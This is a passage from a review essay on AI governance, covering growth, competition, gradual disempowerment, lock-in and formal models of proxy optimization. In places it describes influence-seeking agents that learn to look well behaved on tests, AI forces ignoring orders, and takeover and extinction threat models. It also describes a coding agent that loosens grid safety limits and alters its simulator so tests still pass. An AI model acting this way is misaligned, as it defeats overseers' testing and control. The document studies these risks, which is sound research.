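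The two sides disagree less than these results suggest. Jones and Tonetti also find a growth explosion once machines take over the last tasks, and Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter unless automation spreads fast enough. The main question is how long the last tasks will remain unautomated. Some may remain so for legal reasons. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, leaves out rules that could reserve work for human lawyers and judges. A governing AI might write those rules itself, so it could keep or remove one of the limits on growth.

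Forecasts of economic growth vary accordingly. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares a scenario of 30% annual growth from 2028, based on Leopold Aschenbrenner's work, with one in which annual growth rises to 18% over twenty years. In the slower scenario, the economy would grow more than sixfold in that time, nearly as much as it would in a century of 2% growth. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined a dozen arguments for and against explosive growth and put the odds of it happening by 2100 at about even, but emphasized how uncertain they were.

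The physical world could become unfamiliar even if GDP grew slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of American agriculture, which once employed most workers but became so productive that it now makes up less than 1% of GDP. Automated industry could similarly cover a continent with factories while GDP mostly reflected the rising cost of the work people still did themselves. AI could also cause harm before it speeds up growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks sooner, because an attacker can do great damage by breaking a single link, such as the financial system.

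### Why restraint can lose ground

Growth can also change who makes the decisions. Suppose cautious firms own 99% of an economy's capital and expand by 2% a year, while reckless firms own the rest and expand by 3%. The reckless firms would need about 470 years to own half. If cautious firms grew by 10% and reckless ones by 20%, it would take only 53 years. This would happen even if nobody wanted a reckless economy, as long as caution kept slowing growth and nobody restrained the firms that abandoned it.

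Alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how such pressure could favour proxies over the things they stand for. Trial and error works well for goals that we can measure quickly. A campaign can test different ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test ways to help him work out whether Alice would create the society he wants. Machine learning widens this gap by making easily measured goals much easier to achieve. Police forces judged by reported crime might at first prevent crime, and later suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. People would notice some of these failures and fix the measures, but Christiano expects the fixes eventually to become too complex for human reasoning, so finding them would also depend on trial and error aimed at something easy to measure. A state that tried to slow down would fall behind others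 economically and militarily.

This state would be extreme because proxies rate it far above ordinary ones. Christiano concedes that people would really get richer for a while, and that informed observers could reasonably argue that the AIs' purposes were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. His claim that people will lose the ability to repair their measures seems to be the weakest part of his account. They could use AI to help repair them, though its usefulness depends on whether people can check its work.

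*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. Workers receive around 60% of US national income and consumers account for around 70% of spending, so an economy that ignored them would fail. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers who will obey. If AI did all this work, institutions could prosper without serving people, and competition would push them to use AI. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

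Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well but decide less and less, while the economy increasingly serves AI activities. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Both could happen without a plot, even if every AI did exactly what its user asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to check another would move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI firms and paid everyone an income, for instance, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them, and firms would use their wealth to influence that state.

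Carlsmith accepts that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive but treats the competitiveness of human values as a separate question. Parents who hire a security guard don't need to be strong themselves, because the guard's strength serves their values. If AIs faithfully worked for people, people's values might compete well even though their labour could not. This answers part of the argument for disempowerment, but only as long as people keep the legal right to direct their AIs and know how to do it well.

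### When values themselves are a disadvantage

Carlsmith thinks good values could lose even with perfectly loyal AIs, in two ways. One is a race that leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race. All the participants would prefer to stop, so they have a reason to make an agreement, and better technology might make it easier to verify that they keep it.

In the other, a competitor has an advantage that the good side can't copy without giving up what makes it good. Someone who wants a happy universe can often use the same strategy as a paperclip maximizer: gather resources first and decide how to use them later. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that this generally works. It could fail against what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" agents, which value expansion for its own sake. Such an agent might burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1% sooner. It would have no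 reason to sign a treaty against such waste, though a paperclip maximizer would agree to one. More ordinary disadvantages include refusing to lie, having fragile humans to protect, and stopping to reflect while others act.

Locust-like agents may never arise. If they do, more peaceful agents could keep most of what they have as long as defence in space is easier than attack, although Carlsmith is surprised by how confident some people are that it is. He also questions whether a universe of locusts would be worthless, because they would need intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and any mind that can model itself may be conscious. Markets show that competition can reward serving others, but Carlsmith points out that they serve people in proportion to what they can pay. Overall, he thinks the best futures probably require limits on competition, but he finds the power to impose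 those limits frightening.

### Whether one governing AI would end competition

A single AI with secure authority over the whole world could forbid an arms race or cap the growth of a reckless industry without a rival gaining from its restraint. This is the best argument for having one governing AI, and it applies to races that everyone wants to stop.

But an AI that governed only one country would still face rival states. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that keep humans in charge of defence or regulation to fall behind those that give AI more power. The same pressure could continue after the handover, because governing AIs that take time to consult people could lose ground to those that don't. Firms could be a source of competition too. A governing AI could regulate them, but it would depend on them for equipment and information. The tobacco industry's long campaign to influence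 policy shows how firms can shape the rules meant to restrain them.

Even a world government made up entirely of AI would have to divide its work. It might run thousands of agents, give larger budgets to those that met their targets, and copy the most successful. This competition could favour agents that seek influence. The second part of *What failure looks like* argues that an agent seeking influence for almost any purpose has a reason to do well on whatever test earns it more, so testing for good behaviour may just teach it to look well behaved. Christiano adds that the concern applies equally to a single computer and to a whole economy of interacting agents. Anyone trying to remove such agents has to understand them better than the agents understand the tests, and if AIs do the removing, they are subject to the same pressure.

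We don't know how common influence-seeking agents would be. Christiano mentions the reassuring possibility that training, because it changes successful systems gradually, might produce roughly the right goals before a system is sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence. Whether a governing AI ends competition therefore depends on how much territory it controls and on how well it can inspect its own parts. If it can't inspect them well enough, it could end up like the military leaders in one of Christiano's scenarios, whose automated forces ignore an order.

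Ending competition has drawbacks as well. Carlsmith worries about stagnation and tyranny, and compares suppressing future rivals to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. People under a single world government would also find it harder to tell whether its policies were failing, because they would have no other government's policies to compare them with.

### Futures with many agents

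Power might instead be shared among many AIs with different values, none of them exactly right. Carlsmith has yet to find a strong argument that this would be safer than a single flawed ruler, though many people feel that it would be.

One reason for doubt is that many agents might act as one. If Grace's two rivals, one wanting red things and the other cubes, can make binding agreements, they will do better by turning everything into red cubes than by fighting. Agents that can make credible promises have a reason to settle on any plan they all prefer, and the result may look like the work of a single agent with a combined goal. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to be able to do this. Carlsmith thinks this prediction needs its own evidence, since actual bargaining can fail for many reasons.

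Agents that don't merge could divide the universe among themselves and each optimize its own share. If one fills its share with paperclips and another fills its share with staples, the result is more varied but no better for people who want neither. So if value fragility holds for a single optimizer, it may also hold for many.

Carlsmith considers several replies. With more agents, one is more likely to have the right values, but if slight differences really are disastrous, its values would have to be exactly right, which remains unlikely. Rivals might also hold each agent to, say, 90% of what it could otherwise achieve, and the damage might come mainly from pursuing the last 10%. He struggles to find a convincing example, and notes that an agent limited by rivals can still pursue the most that its situation allows. A third reply is that agents in constant contact, as in an ecosystem or a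 lively city, create something healthier than any of them would alone. He thinks this deserves more study but can't yet say why the result would be good by the standards of someone whose values no agent shares.

All three replies are about what the agents would finally produce. Plurality might do more good before then, by letting people compare systems and leave the bad ones while they still can. It would then protect value by making mistakes easier to correct rather than by making optimization milder. That benefit disappears if the agents agree to act as one, or if competition forces them all to adopt the same policies.

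### How choices compound

Past choices can also constrain present ones, which is called path dependence. Lock-in occurs when a choice becomes hard to reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of railway gauges. Before the American Civil War, the United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges, and the Union's victory helped make one of them standard. After that, a better gauge would have had to be good enough to justify replacing tracks and trains everywhere at once. The paper cites research that attributes lock-in less to technical superiority than to coordination, sunk costs, organizational routines and sometimes small accidents.

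Lock-in becomes dangerous when the locked-in choice contains an error that grows as conditions change. Without such an error, it may do little harm, as with a standard railway gauge that is not the best one. Jedlička suggests that early choices about training data and rules of conduct could leave "foundational imprints" on AI models that pass to their successors. A flaw that hardly matters in an office assistant might then persist in a system that allocates a country's water.

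Under a governing AI, choices could compound in at least two ways. First, each decision changes the physical starting point for the next. A country that builds its cities around automated transport can't easily return to human drivers, even if it regrets the change. Second, decisions change institutions. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills that they think AI will soon replace, which makes the replacement more necessary. A civil service that has recruited no economists for thirty years can't take back economic policy at short notice.

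Third, decisions change the people who judge them. Children who grow up with AI teachers and companions may want different things than their grandparents did, and a governing AI would influence what they learn. An AI that measured its success by public approval could improve its score by changing its policies or by changing what people want. It might change what people want without intending to manipulate them, by repeating whatever had raised approval before.

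On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared large-scale delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. By then, he said, the collective system would be much more powerful than humans and could stop them from undoing the changes. Almost all the "people" doing anything in the world would be AIs that didn't want the changes undone.

Small changes do not necessarily add up to a large one. If a hundred changes of equal size each push society in a random direction along some scale, it typically ends up about ten steps from where it started, compared with a hundred steps if they all push the same way. Competition can keep changes going in one direction by rewarding whatever increases output or power year after year, and a flawed proxy that nobody revises could have the same effect.

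### Whether slow change is safer

An AI that redesigned civilization in one step would need values that were reliable in conditions nobody had seen, whereas one that changed 1% of things a year would only need to be right about conditions slightly different from the current ones. People could live with each year's changes, object to what they disliked, and correct the AI's proxy for their values before the next step. A civilization could eventually end up very different from how it began without its AI ever having to make a large guess about what people want.

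Jedlička criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. History gives some reason to expect that people will object. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters negotiated limits on AI after a strike in 2023. Many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

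He doesn't conclude that all will be well, and thinks that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could provoke serious social conflict. His examples are also limited evidence. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed them, the kind of dependence that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove. They add that states with advanced AI might be able to predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect.

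Each step can also look acceptable compared with the last. Suppose an AI drafts half of a country's laws this year and 51% next year. Nobody would protest the difference, but in fifty years people could have almost no part in lawmaking without having voted on whether they wanted that. Meanwhile, output might rise and crime might fall, so people tracking the usual measures would see no warning. Christiano thinks there may never be a definite point at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

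Comparing each state with a fixed starting point, as well as with the year before, would catch slow drift, but it would also count moral progress as drift. Many people in 1800 would have rejected votes for women, and few people today think their objection should have settled the matter. If the people whose standard defines true value are changing, we need a way to tell whether learning and debate changed their minds or the system did, and none of the arguments for gradual change provides one.

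How gradual a change is also depends on how often people can correct it. An economy growing 2% a year grows by about 8% over a legislature's four-year term. At 20% a year, it more than doubles before the next election. People could therefore have less time to correct changes even if no single month's change seemed dramatic.

Early success could also make people less careful. Christiano points out that if they handle small failures well, they may never have a medium-sized one that convinces them to invest in stronger protection. They would then have a long record of successful corrections when they met the first failure too large to correct.

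## Formal models of what a partial measure of value leaves out

People probably can't list everything they care about, so the goals they gave a governing AI would probably omit something. According to the arguments about resources and competition, an AI that pursued such goals hard enough would sacrifice whatever the goals omitted. Mathematical models let us check when this follows and how much people would lose. Nearly all of these models assume that the AI optimizes until it reaches the limit of what is feasible, so they address only whether its values would fail at that limit.

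### The resource theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world by a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. True value V rises whenever any feature rises and the others stay the same. Every state has a cost, which also rises with each feature, and a state is feasible only if its cost is within a fixed budget. Each feature has a minimum value. The proxy U depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. The AI moves the world through feasible states until U is as high as possible. The model doesn't specify the route, so its results don't depend on the method of optimization.

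Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and nothing can fall below zero, so V starts at 18. If the AI raises the tracked features, revenue and engagement, together and lowers diversity and well-being together, V first climbs to 20, when all four features equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.07 each and diversity and well-being are at zero. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own version, V eventually fell below its starting level whichever two features the proxy tracked.

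Their first theorem is that if the AI settles at a state where U is as high as possible, every untracked feature is at its minimum. The proof takes five steps:

1. Suppose the AI has settled at such a state, but an untracked feature, such as diversity, is still above its minimum.
2. Lower diversity slightly. U stays the same, because the proxy doesn't count diversity.
3. The new state costs less, because cost rises with every feature. Some of the budget is now unspent.
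4. Spend it on a tracked feature, such as revenue. Cost changes smoothly, so some small increase is affordable.
5. U is now higher than it was, so the first state did not have the highest possible U after all.

The third step depends on the strong assumption that every feature draws on the same budget. That assumption would fail in the earlier case where farms and forest needed different kinds of land.

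The theorem also doesn't show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that it "may not even be suboptimal", and Neth gives an example where it is optimal. Let x and y be two features that can't fall below zero, with x + y at most 5. If V is x + 2y and U is just y, the AI chooses (0, 5), which is also the best state for people. They care about x, but a unit of y adds twice as much to V and uses up the same amount of the limit.

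### A worked example

Neth's society shows how the loss arises. In it, happiness x and beauty y can't fall below zero and must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Let V be x + y and the proxy be x alone. Starting from (3, 3), the AI could take the following path.

| Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | Cost (2^x + 2^y) | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
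| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

At first the AI uses only the unused part of the budget, and people gain. After that, more happiness means less beauty, and the trade-off steadily worsens because each extra unit of happiness doubles the amount of the budget that happiness uses. At (4, 2), the whole gain has been lost. The last quarter of a unit of happiness then reduces beauty by two units. By the end of the path, a tiny increase in happiness reduces beauty by 19 times as much.

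If the society starts at (2, 2) instead, the AI finishes at the same place, but V has risen from 4 to 4.25, so people are slightly better off than if they had never used the AI. They would have been much better off stopping it at (4, 2), which it could have reached without reducing beauty.

The result also depends on how low beauty can fall. If it could fall to −10, the AI would push it there to gain less than 0.1 of a unit of happiness, and V would drop to about −5.7.

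### When full optimization leaves people worse off

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem uses a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, ignoring the minimums, the states that are within budget and reach a given level of true value form a closed and bounded set, whatever level is chosen. So if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually either exceed the budget or fall below the chosen level.

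Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds exactly when fully optimizing any incomplete proxy would push V below any given level, provided that some untracked feature has a low enough minimum. They also show that, under some technical conditions, Compactness holds if the value people get from each extra unit of cost shrinks towards zero as a feature grows. For example, a city's fiftieth park may do less good than its first, and may cost more because the cheap land has gone.

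Neth objects that the condition is too weak to explain why optimizing a proxy does harm. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness, yet people who start at (2, 2) end up better off, because beauty can't fall below zero. The theorem shows only that they would end up worse off if that minimum were low enough.

He also objects that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every standard of value on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state can be worse than some worst level, then every affordable state reaches that level. Once we ignore the minimums, the affordable states include some with any amount of ugliness, so the set is unbounded and Compactness fails. But a limit to how bad things can get doesn't stop a proxy from doing harm. Neth replaces V = x + y with

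V = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)),

which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks states exactly as before. The AI still moves from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0), and people still prefer the first.

On the new scale, though, V falls only from about 0.998 to 0.986. We can tell from a ranking that people would be worse off, but we need a scale to tell whether the change is a disaster or a slight disappointment.

Neth proposes two conditions to replace Compactness. Under *Minimal Balance*, every feasible state with the highest V has at least one untracked feature above its minimum. Full optimization drives all untracked features to their minimums, so it can't reach any of these states. Neth motivates the condition by imagining the features as people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. A fair bargain would leave something for at least one of the people the proxy ignores.

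Minimal Balance holds in the happiness and beauty example, where the best state is (3.32, 3.32), with a V of 6.64. Fully optimizing happiness therefore loses about 2.4 units of V compared with the best state. Neth points out that people should be willing to give up as much as that to discover and use the true standard instead of the proxy. But an outcome can fall short of the best state and still improve on the present, as it did from (2, 2).

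*Actual Balance* is stricter. It requires that some untracked feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. When both are true, full optimization must leave people worse off than they are now. The condition holds at (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty has a V above 4.25. It fails at (2, 2). Neth gives the example of an academic department that counts publications. Publishing many more papers might make up for a slight fall in their significance, but no number of papers would make up for their having none.

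Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the present world is at least somewhat balanced. It is less clear whether it would still hold under a governing AI, because technology could greatly enlarge the budget. With a budget of 1,000 instead of 20, an AI that counted only happiness would end at about (9.96, 0), where V is 9.96. That is well above the 6 that people had at (3, 3), but a balanced state would have given them nearly 18. If V were x × y instead of x + y, a world without beauty would be worth zero however large the budget was.

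The outcome therefore depends on whether more of one good thing can make up for losing another completely. Extra food can make up for having fewer kinds of food, but not for having no water. People might gain even from full optimization of a proxy if it omits only things they could give up in exchange for great abundance, but abundance won't help if the proxy omits even one thing that everything else depends on for its value, such as consciousness.

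### Proxies that are right almost everywhere

A proxy that omits no feature can also fail if it agrees with true value in almost every state but is badly wrong in a few. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who can guarantee that an AI's values pass a test of similarity to V, and who then release the AI to optimize the world.

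The paper defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a starting set of probabilities for different states, a target and a level of power k, and gives new probabilities. When k is zero, the probabilities don't change. As k grows, the expected score on the target never falls. As k grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states that score close to the maximum, and the expected score approaches that maximum. One such rule, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each state's probability by e^(kU), where U is the state's score on the target, and rescales the results so they add up to one.

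Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it without limit lowers V to its lowest possible level, whichever optimizer the AI uses and whatever the starting probabilities. They call the outcome a partial catastrophe if V ends at or below some chosen level.

In their railway example, an AI controls two switches at a junction. Each switch can send one train straight or make it turn. Turning wastes time, and if both trains turn, they crash.

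| Setting | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is exactly right about three of the four settings. If all four are equally likely at the start, a Boltzmann optimizer raises the chance of a crash from 25% to about 31% when it is weak (k = 1), 70% at k = 10, and 99% when it is strong (k = 50).

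Cross and colleagues prove that when the number of states is finite and people consider none of them perfect, a proxy can be catastrophic even if it is wrong about only one state. A test that tolerates one error could therefore pass such a proxy. With two switches, the proxy would be wrong about a quarter of the settings, which would be hard to miss. But twenty switches have about a million settings, so a proxy could be right about 99.9999% of them and still rate the crash highest.

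A proxy needs more errors to be catastrophic if people consider some states perfect. It has to undervalue every perfect state as well as overvalue the worst state, because otherwise some optimizers could settle on a perfect state. If people distinguish at least three levels of value and consider m states perfect, the proxy needs at least m + 1 errors. People who would be fully satisfied with many different futures are therefore harder to harm in this way.

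For a continuous world, the paper represents a state as a point in an n-dimensional box, with coordinates that could stand for the positions of atoms. V varies smoothly between 0 and 1. The researchers sample states and make sure that the probability of U and V differing by more than a tolerance α is less than β. A catastrophic proxy passes this test however small α and β are.

The proof constructs such a proxy. It starts with a copy of V and trims the highest and lowest values by less than α, so that no state scores exactly 0 or 1. It then adds a spike that rises to 1 at a state people consider the worst possible, which makes that state the proxy's only maximum. A downward spike elsewhere ensures that the proxy still covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The proxy is wrong by more than α only at the two spikes, which can be made thin enough that sampling is unlikely to hit them. Unlimited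 optimization of the proxy finds the upward spike and so selects the worst state.

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this proxy is "not particularly natural". They prove that disastrous proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. To estimate that likelihood, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each proxy that passes the test. They suggest assuming that simpler proxies are more probable, since some evidence indicates that machine learning favours simple functions. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and the choice of language can make the probability of any given function almost arbitrarily large or small.

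The result is less artificial than the thinness of the spikes may make it seem. In a world with many dimensions, a region can be wide and still occupy almost none of the space. A region that covers half the range of each of 100 variables makes up less than one part in 10³⁰ of the whole. Random sampling would almost never find it, even though it contains a vast range of possible worlds. A learned proxy could be wrong there simply because nobody had provided any examples from the region, so its errors wouldn't need to be thin spikes.

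A guarantee that covered every state would be much more useful. Suppose U and V never differ by more than ε in any state that the AI could reach. Let a be the state that the AI chooses because it has the highest U, and let b be the state that is best for people. Then V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε, so the AI's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best state. If the error is at most 0.01 in every state, people lose at most 0.02, however powerful the AI is.

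So a "nearly right" AI could be quite safe if it is nearly right in every situation, but extremely dangerous if it is badly wrong in a few. Testing a sample of situations can't by itself show that the AI is nearly right in every situation, since the errors that matter may all lie outside the sample.

### Proxies that count everything but weigh it wrongly

An AI that cares about every feature people care about could still trade one feature for another at the wrong rate. Cross and colleagues call its measure of value a tradeoff proxy. They show that the worst outcome such a proxy can produce depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no feature can rise without another falling. An AI that values every feature will always end on the frontier. But if the features are bounded, then for any state on the frontier, some tradeoff proxy ranks that state above all others. The worst tradeoff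 proxy therefore leads to the frontier state with the lowest V.

The paper's example is an AI that manages a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it trades one off against the other at the wrong rate, it could buy the cheapest possible ingredients and serve as many meals as it can to customers who get no satisfaction from them.

The happiness and beauty example shows how large the error in the weights has to be before people lose much value. An AI that counts happiness twice as heavily as beauty chooses about (3.74, 2.74), so V is 6.47, compared with a best possible 6.64. If it counts happiness four times as heavily, it chooses (4, 2), and V is 6. At twenty times, it chooses (4.25, 0), the same state it would choose if it ignored beauty. People lose little from a moderate error here because the frontier is curved, so each further gain in happiness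 requires giving up more beauty as the AI moves away from the balanced state.

Counting every feature also rules out the worst states in this example. The lowest V on the frontier is 4.25, whereas the feasible state (0, 0) has a V of zero. A tradeoff proxy can bring V down to its lowest possible level only if the set of feasible states has an unusual shape, which Cross and colleagues think is possible but not very natural.

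A small reward can matter a great deal when an AI can collect it forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a small reward for an instrumental goal, something useful only as a step towards what people really want. In its main example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward M but commits the AI to a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy gives M/20 for each period spent at the intermediate step. If a full cycle takes 100 periods, pursuing the real goal earns about M/100 per period, while waiting at the intermediate step earns M/20, so the AI waits forever and people get nothing.

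This is consistent with the 2ε limit. The error of M/20 is small relative to M but five times the M/100 per period that anyone could achieve. A governing AI that valued economic reserves slightly for their own sake might similarly save indefinitely for emergencies and never spend enough when one came.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to the question of likelihood by calculating how much information about true value a proxy must contain to be safe. In their model, an AI that acts at random does little harm, because rearranging the world takes skill, but one that skilfully pursues a random goal does a great deal. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the levels these two AIs reach.

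Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so its code still passes. People could correct this fault in the reward once they noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

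Their main theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, and that people specify the proxy without knowing which outcomes the AI will be able to bring about. Let p be the largest chance that any given outcome turns out to be attainable, t the safety threshold, and b a level slightly above what people could expect from an AI with a random goal. In bits, a safe proxy must contain at least

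(1/p) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))].

The part in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p is needed because any one safe outcome may prove unattainable. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy has to be informative about roughly a million of them.

With t = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p = one in a billion, the result is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is small compared with what AI developers already use for training. Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger number, suggesting that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The requirement could therefore be modest or impossible, depending on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

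It also depends on assuming that outcomes are independent, so that learning one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. People and trained models both generalize from examples, and need far less information if they do it well. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the AI generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, and argue that the information required could still be very large. But much of what people want from a learned proxy is generalization between groups, such as recognizing that an unfamiliar kind of accident is bad because it kills people. The theorem doesn't apply if training achieves that.

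### From the models to a governing AI

Features compete in the resource theorem, but real ones often rise together, partly because real societies are rarely at the limit of what is feasible. A poorly run country can increase its citizens' income, health and education at once, just as the society at (3, 3) could become happier without losing any beauty. A governing AI could produce years of this kind of progress by removing waste, and people might conclude that its proxy was sound.

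Features can also rise together because one helps to produce another, which breaks the third step of the proof. Suppose an AI that counts only grain has 100 units of land and leaves w of them wild. Wild land supports insects that pollinate the crops, so the harvest is (100 − w) × (20 + w). With no wild land, the harvest is 2,000. The AI does best by leaving 40 units wild, which raises the harvest to 3,600.

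The AI would protect wild land only as far as that land was useful. People who love wild places might want 60 units but would get 40, and if the AI developed robots that pollinated crops just as well, it would have no reason to leave any. The same applies to people in Kulveit and colleagues' account, where institutions serve citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work, and would have less reason to serve them if AI did that work instead. Neth shows that the resource theorem also covers a proxy that tracks a feature people don't care about, but that was correlated in the past with what they do care about.

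The theorems describe where optimization ends but not how long a society would take to get there, which could be a day or ten thousand years. Neth accepts that his conclusions hold only in the long run, and that calculating the speed requires further assumptions about how the AI moves through the possible states. People would never reach the final state if they revised the proxy in time, or stopped the AI when they saw conditions getting worse. Neth also notes that an AI without full control might be unable to drive a neglected feature to its minimum, though disasters and hostile agents could just as easily make matters worse, and could make it harder to tell whether the proxy was to blame.

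Minimums can limit the loss as well, and people could try to raise them by law. If a constitution required at least 2 units of beauty, an AI that counted only happiness but obeyed the constitution would stop at (4, 2), and the society that started at (3, 3) would lose nothing. But people can only set a minimum for something they can name and measure, and they could have included such a thing in the proxy. The features most at risk are those that nobody thought of or knows how to measure, and their natural minimums may be very low, just as the natural minimum for the number of living people is zero.

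### What a model must contain

These models include people only as the source of V. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask what a model would need to contain to test the most serious claim of this kind, that almost any goal pursued to the extreme would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true. They also distinguish it from a quantitative claim about how much optimization would be enough to cause extinction, which a result about the limit can't establish.

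They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has pointed a rocket at the Moon, and Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model can test Bob's argument without being accurate in every respect, but it must include the Moon's motion. If Alice calculates the path to a stationary Moon, even a rigorous result has no bearing on his objection.

The argument for extinction they examine has four steps. First, people can't specify their values perfectly. Second, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to disrupt its environment for resources. Third, people depend on that environment, so enough disruption would kill them. Fourth, a sufficiently powerful AI could get around any restrictions.

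Kovarik and colleagues derive a requirement from each step:

- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" can't be basic elements of the model, because part of the difficulty is in defining them. A game in which the AI chooses between buttons labelled "help" and "harm" would be useless.
- The AI must be able to modify or dismantle almost everything. Objects in many virtual worlds are just scenery.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
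- The AI must have at least one realistic way around restrictions. The model might contain other agents that respond flexibly to it, let it copy itself, place every restriction inside the environment where the AI can tamper with it, or behave in ways its designers didn't foresee.

Kovarik and colleagues add that the designers must have tried to make the model reflect reality. For a rigorous proof, experts must also be able to find nearly optimal strategies and show that they are nearly optimal. These requirements conflict, because decision problems simple enough to solve leave out most of the argument, and nobody can solve the real world in full. They therefore raise the possibility that current science couldn't detect the danger in advance even if it were real.

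The resource theorem uses a model simple enough to solve. Diversity and well-being are numbers in a list, the AI can't take anything apart or copy itself, and its budget never changes. That is reasonable for studying what happens to features that a proxy omits, which is a narrower question than extinction. The model of a world made of atoms meets the first requirement better, since people's values could depend on complicated arrangements of those atoms. But it doesn't describe how one arrangement leads to another, so it can't show whether an AI could reach the spike. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that an environment too complex for proofs could still be useful for experiments.

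## Formal results on heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

The resource theorem and similar models leave out how often a proxy makes large mistakes. Another group of theorems includes this by treating true value V and error X as random quantities, with U = V + X as before. These theorems describe what happens to V when a process accepts only states with very high U. The result depends mainly on how quickly large values of V and X become rare.

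A distribution's tail is the probability of values above x, for large x. A quantity is light-tailed if this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as e^(−x), as it does for normally distributed quantities. A quantity is heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential, as with financial returns. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities add up to something very large, usually one of them is enormous and the other is ordinary.

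### Selecting states above a threshold

Suppose a governing AI picks at random among all states with a proxy score U of at least t, so a higher t means more optimization pressure. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how the expected true value, E[V | U ≥ t], behaves as t grows without limit. They suggest that this rule could describe a satisficer that takes random acceptable actions. Their two theorems, which build on results in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, both assume that V and the error X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

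Under the theorem for light-tailed error, expected V grows without limit, provided that V has no upper bound and the ratio Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) approaches zero. The second condition, which normal errors meet, means that each further unit of error is less likely than the last. The result is easiest to see when errors have a maximum. If no error can exceed 100, a score of 1,000 requires a V of at least 900.

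Under the theorem for heavy-tailed error, expected V returns to its average without optimization, a result Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The error X must be subexponential, which is a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. It means that, for large x, the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed x as a single error is. V must also have a much lighter tail than X, so that t^p × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) approaches zero as t grows, for some p greater than 1.

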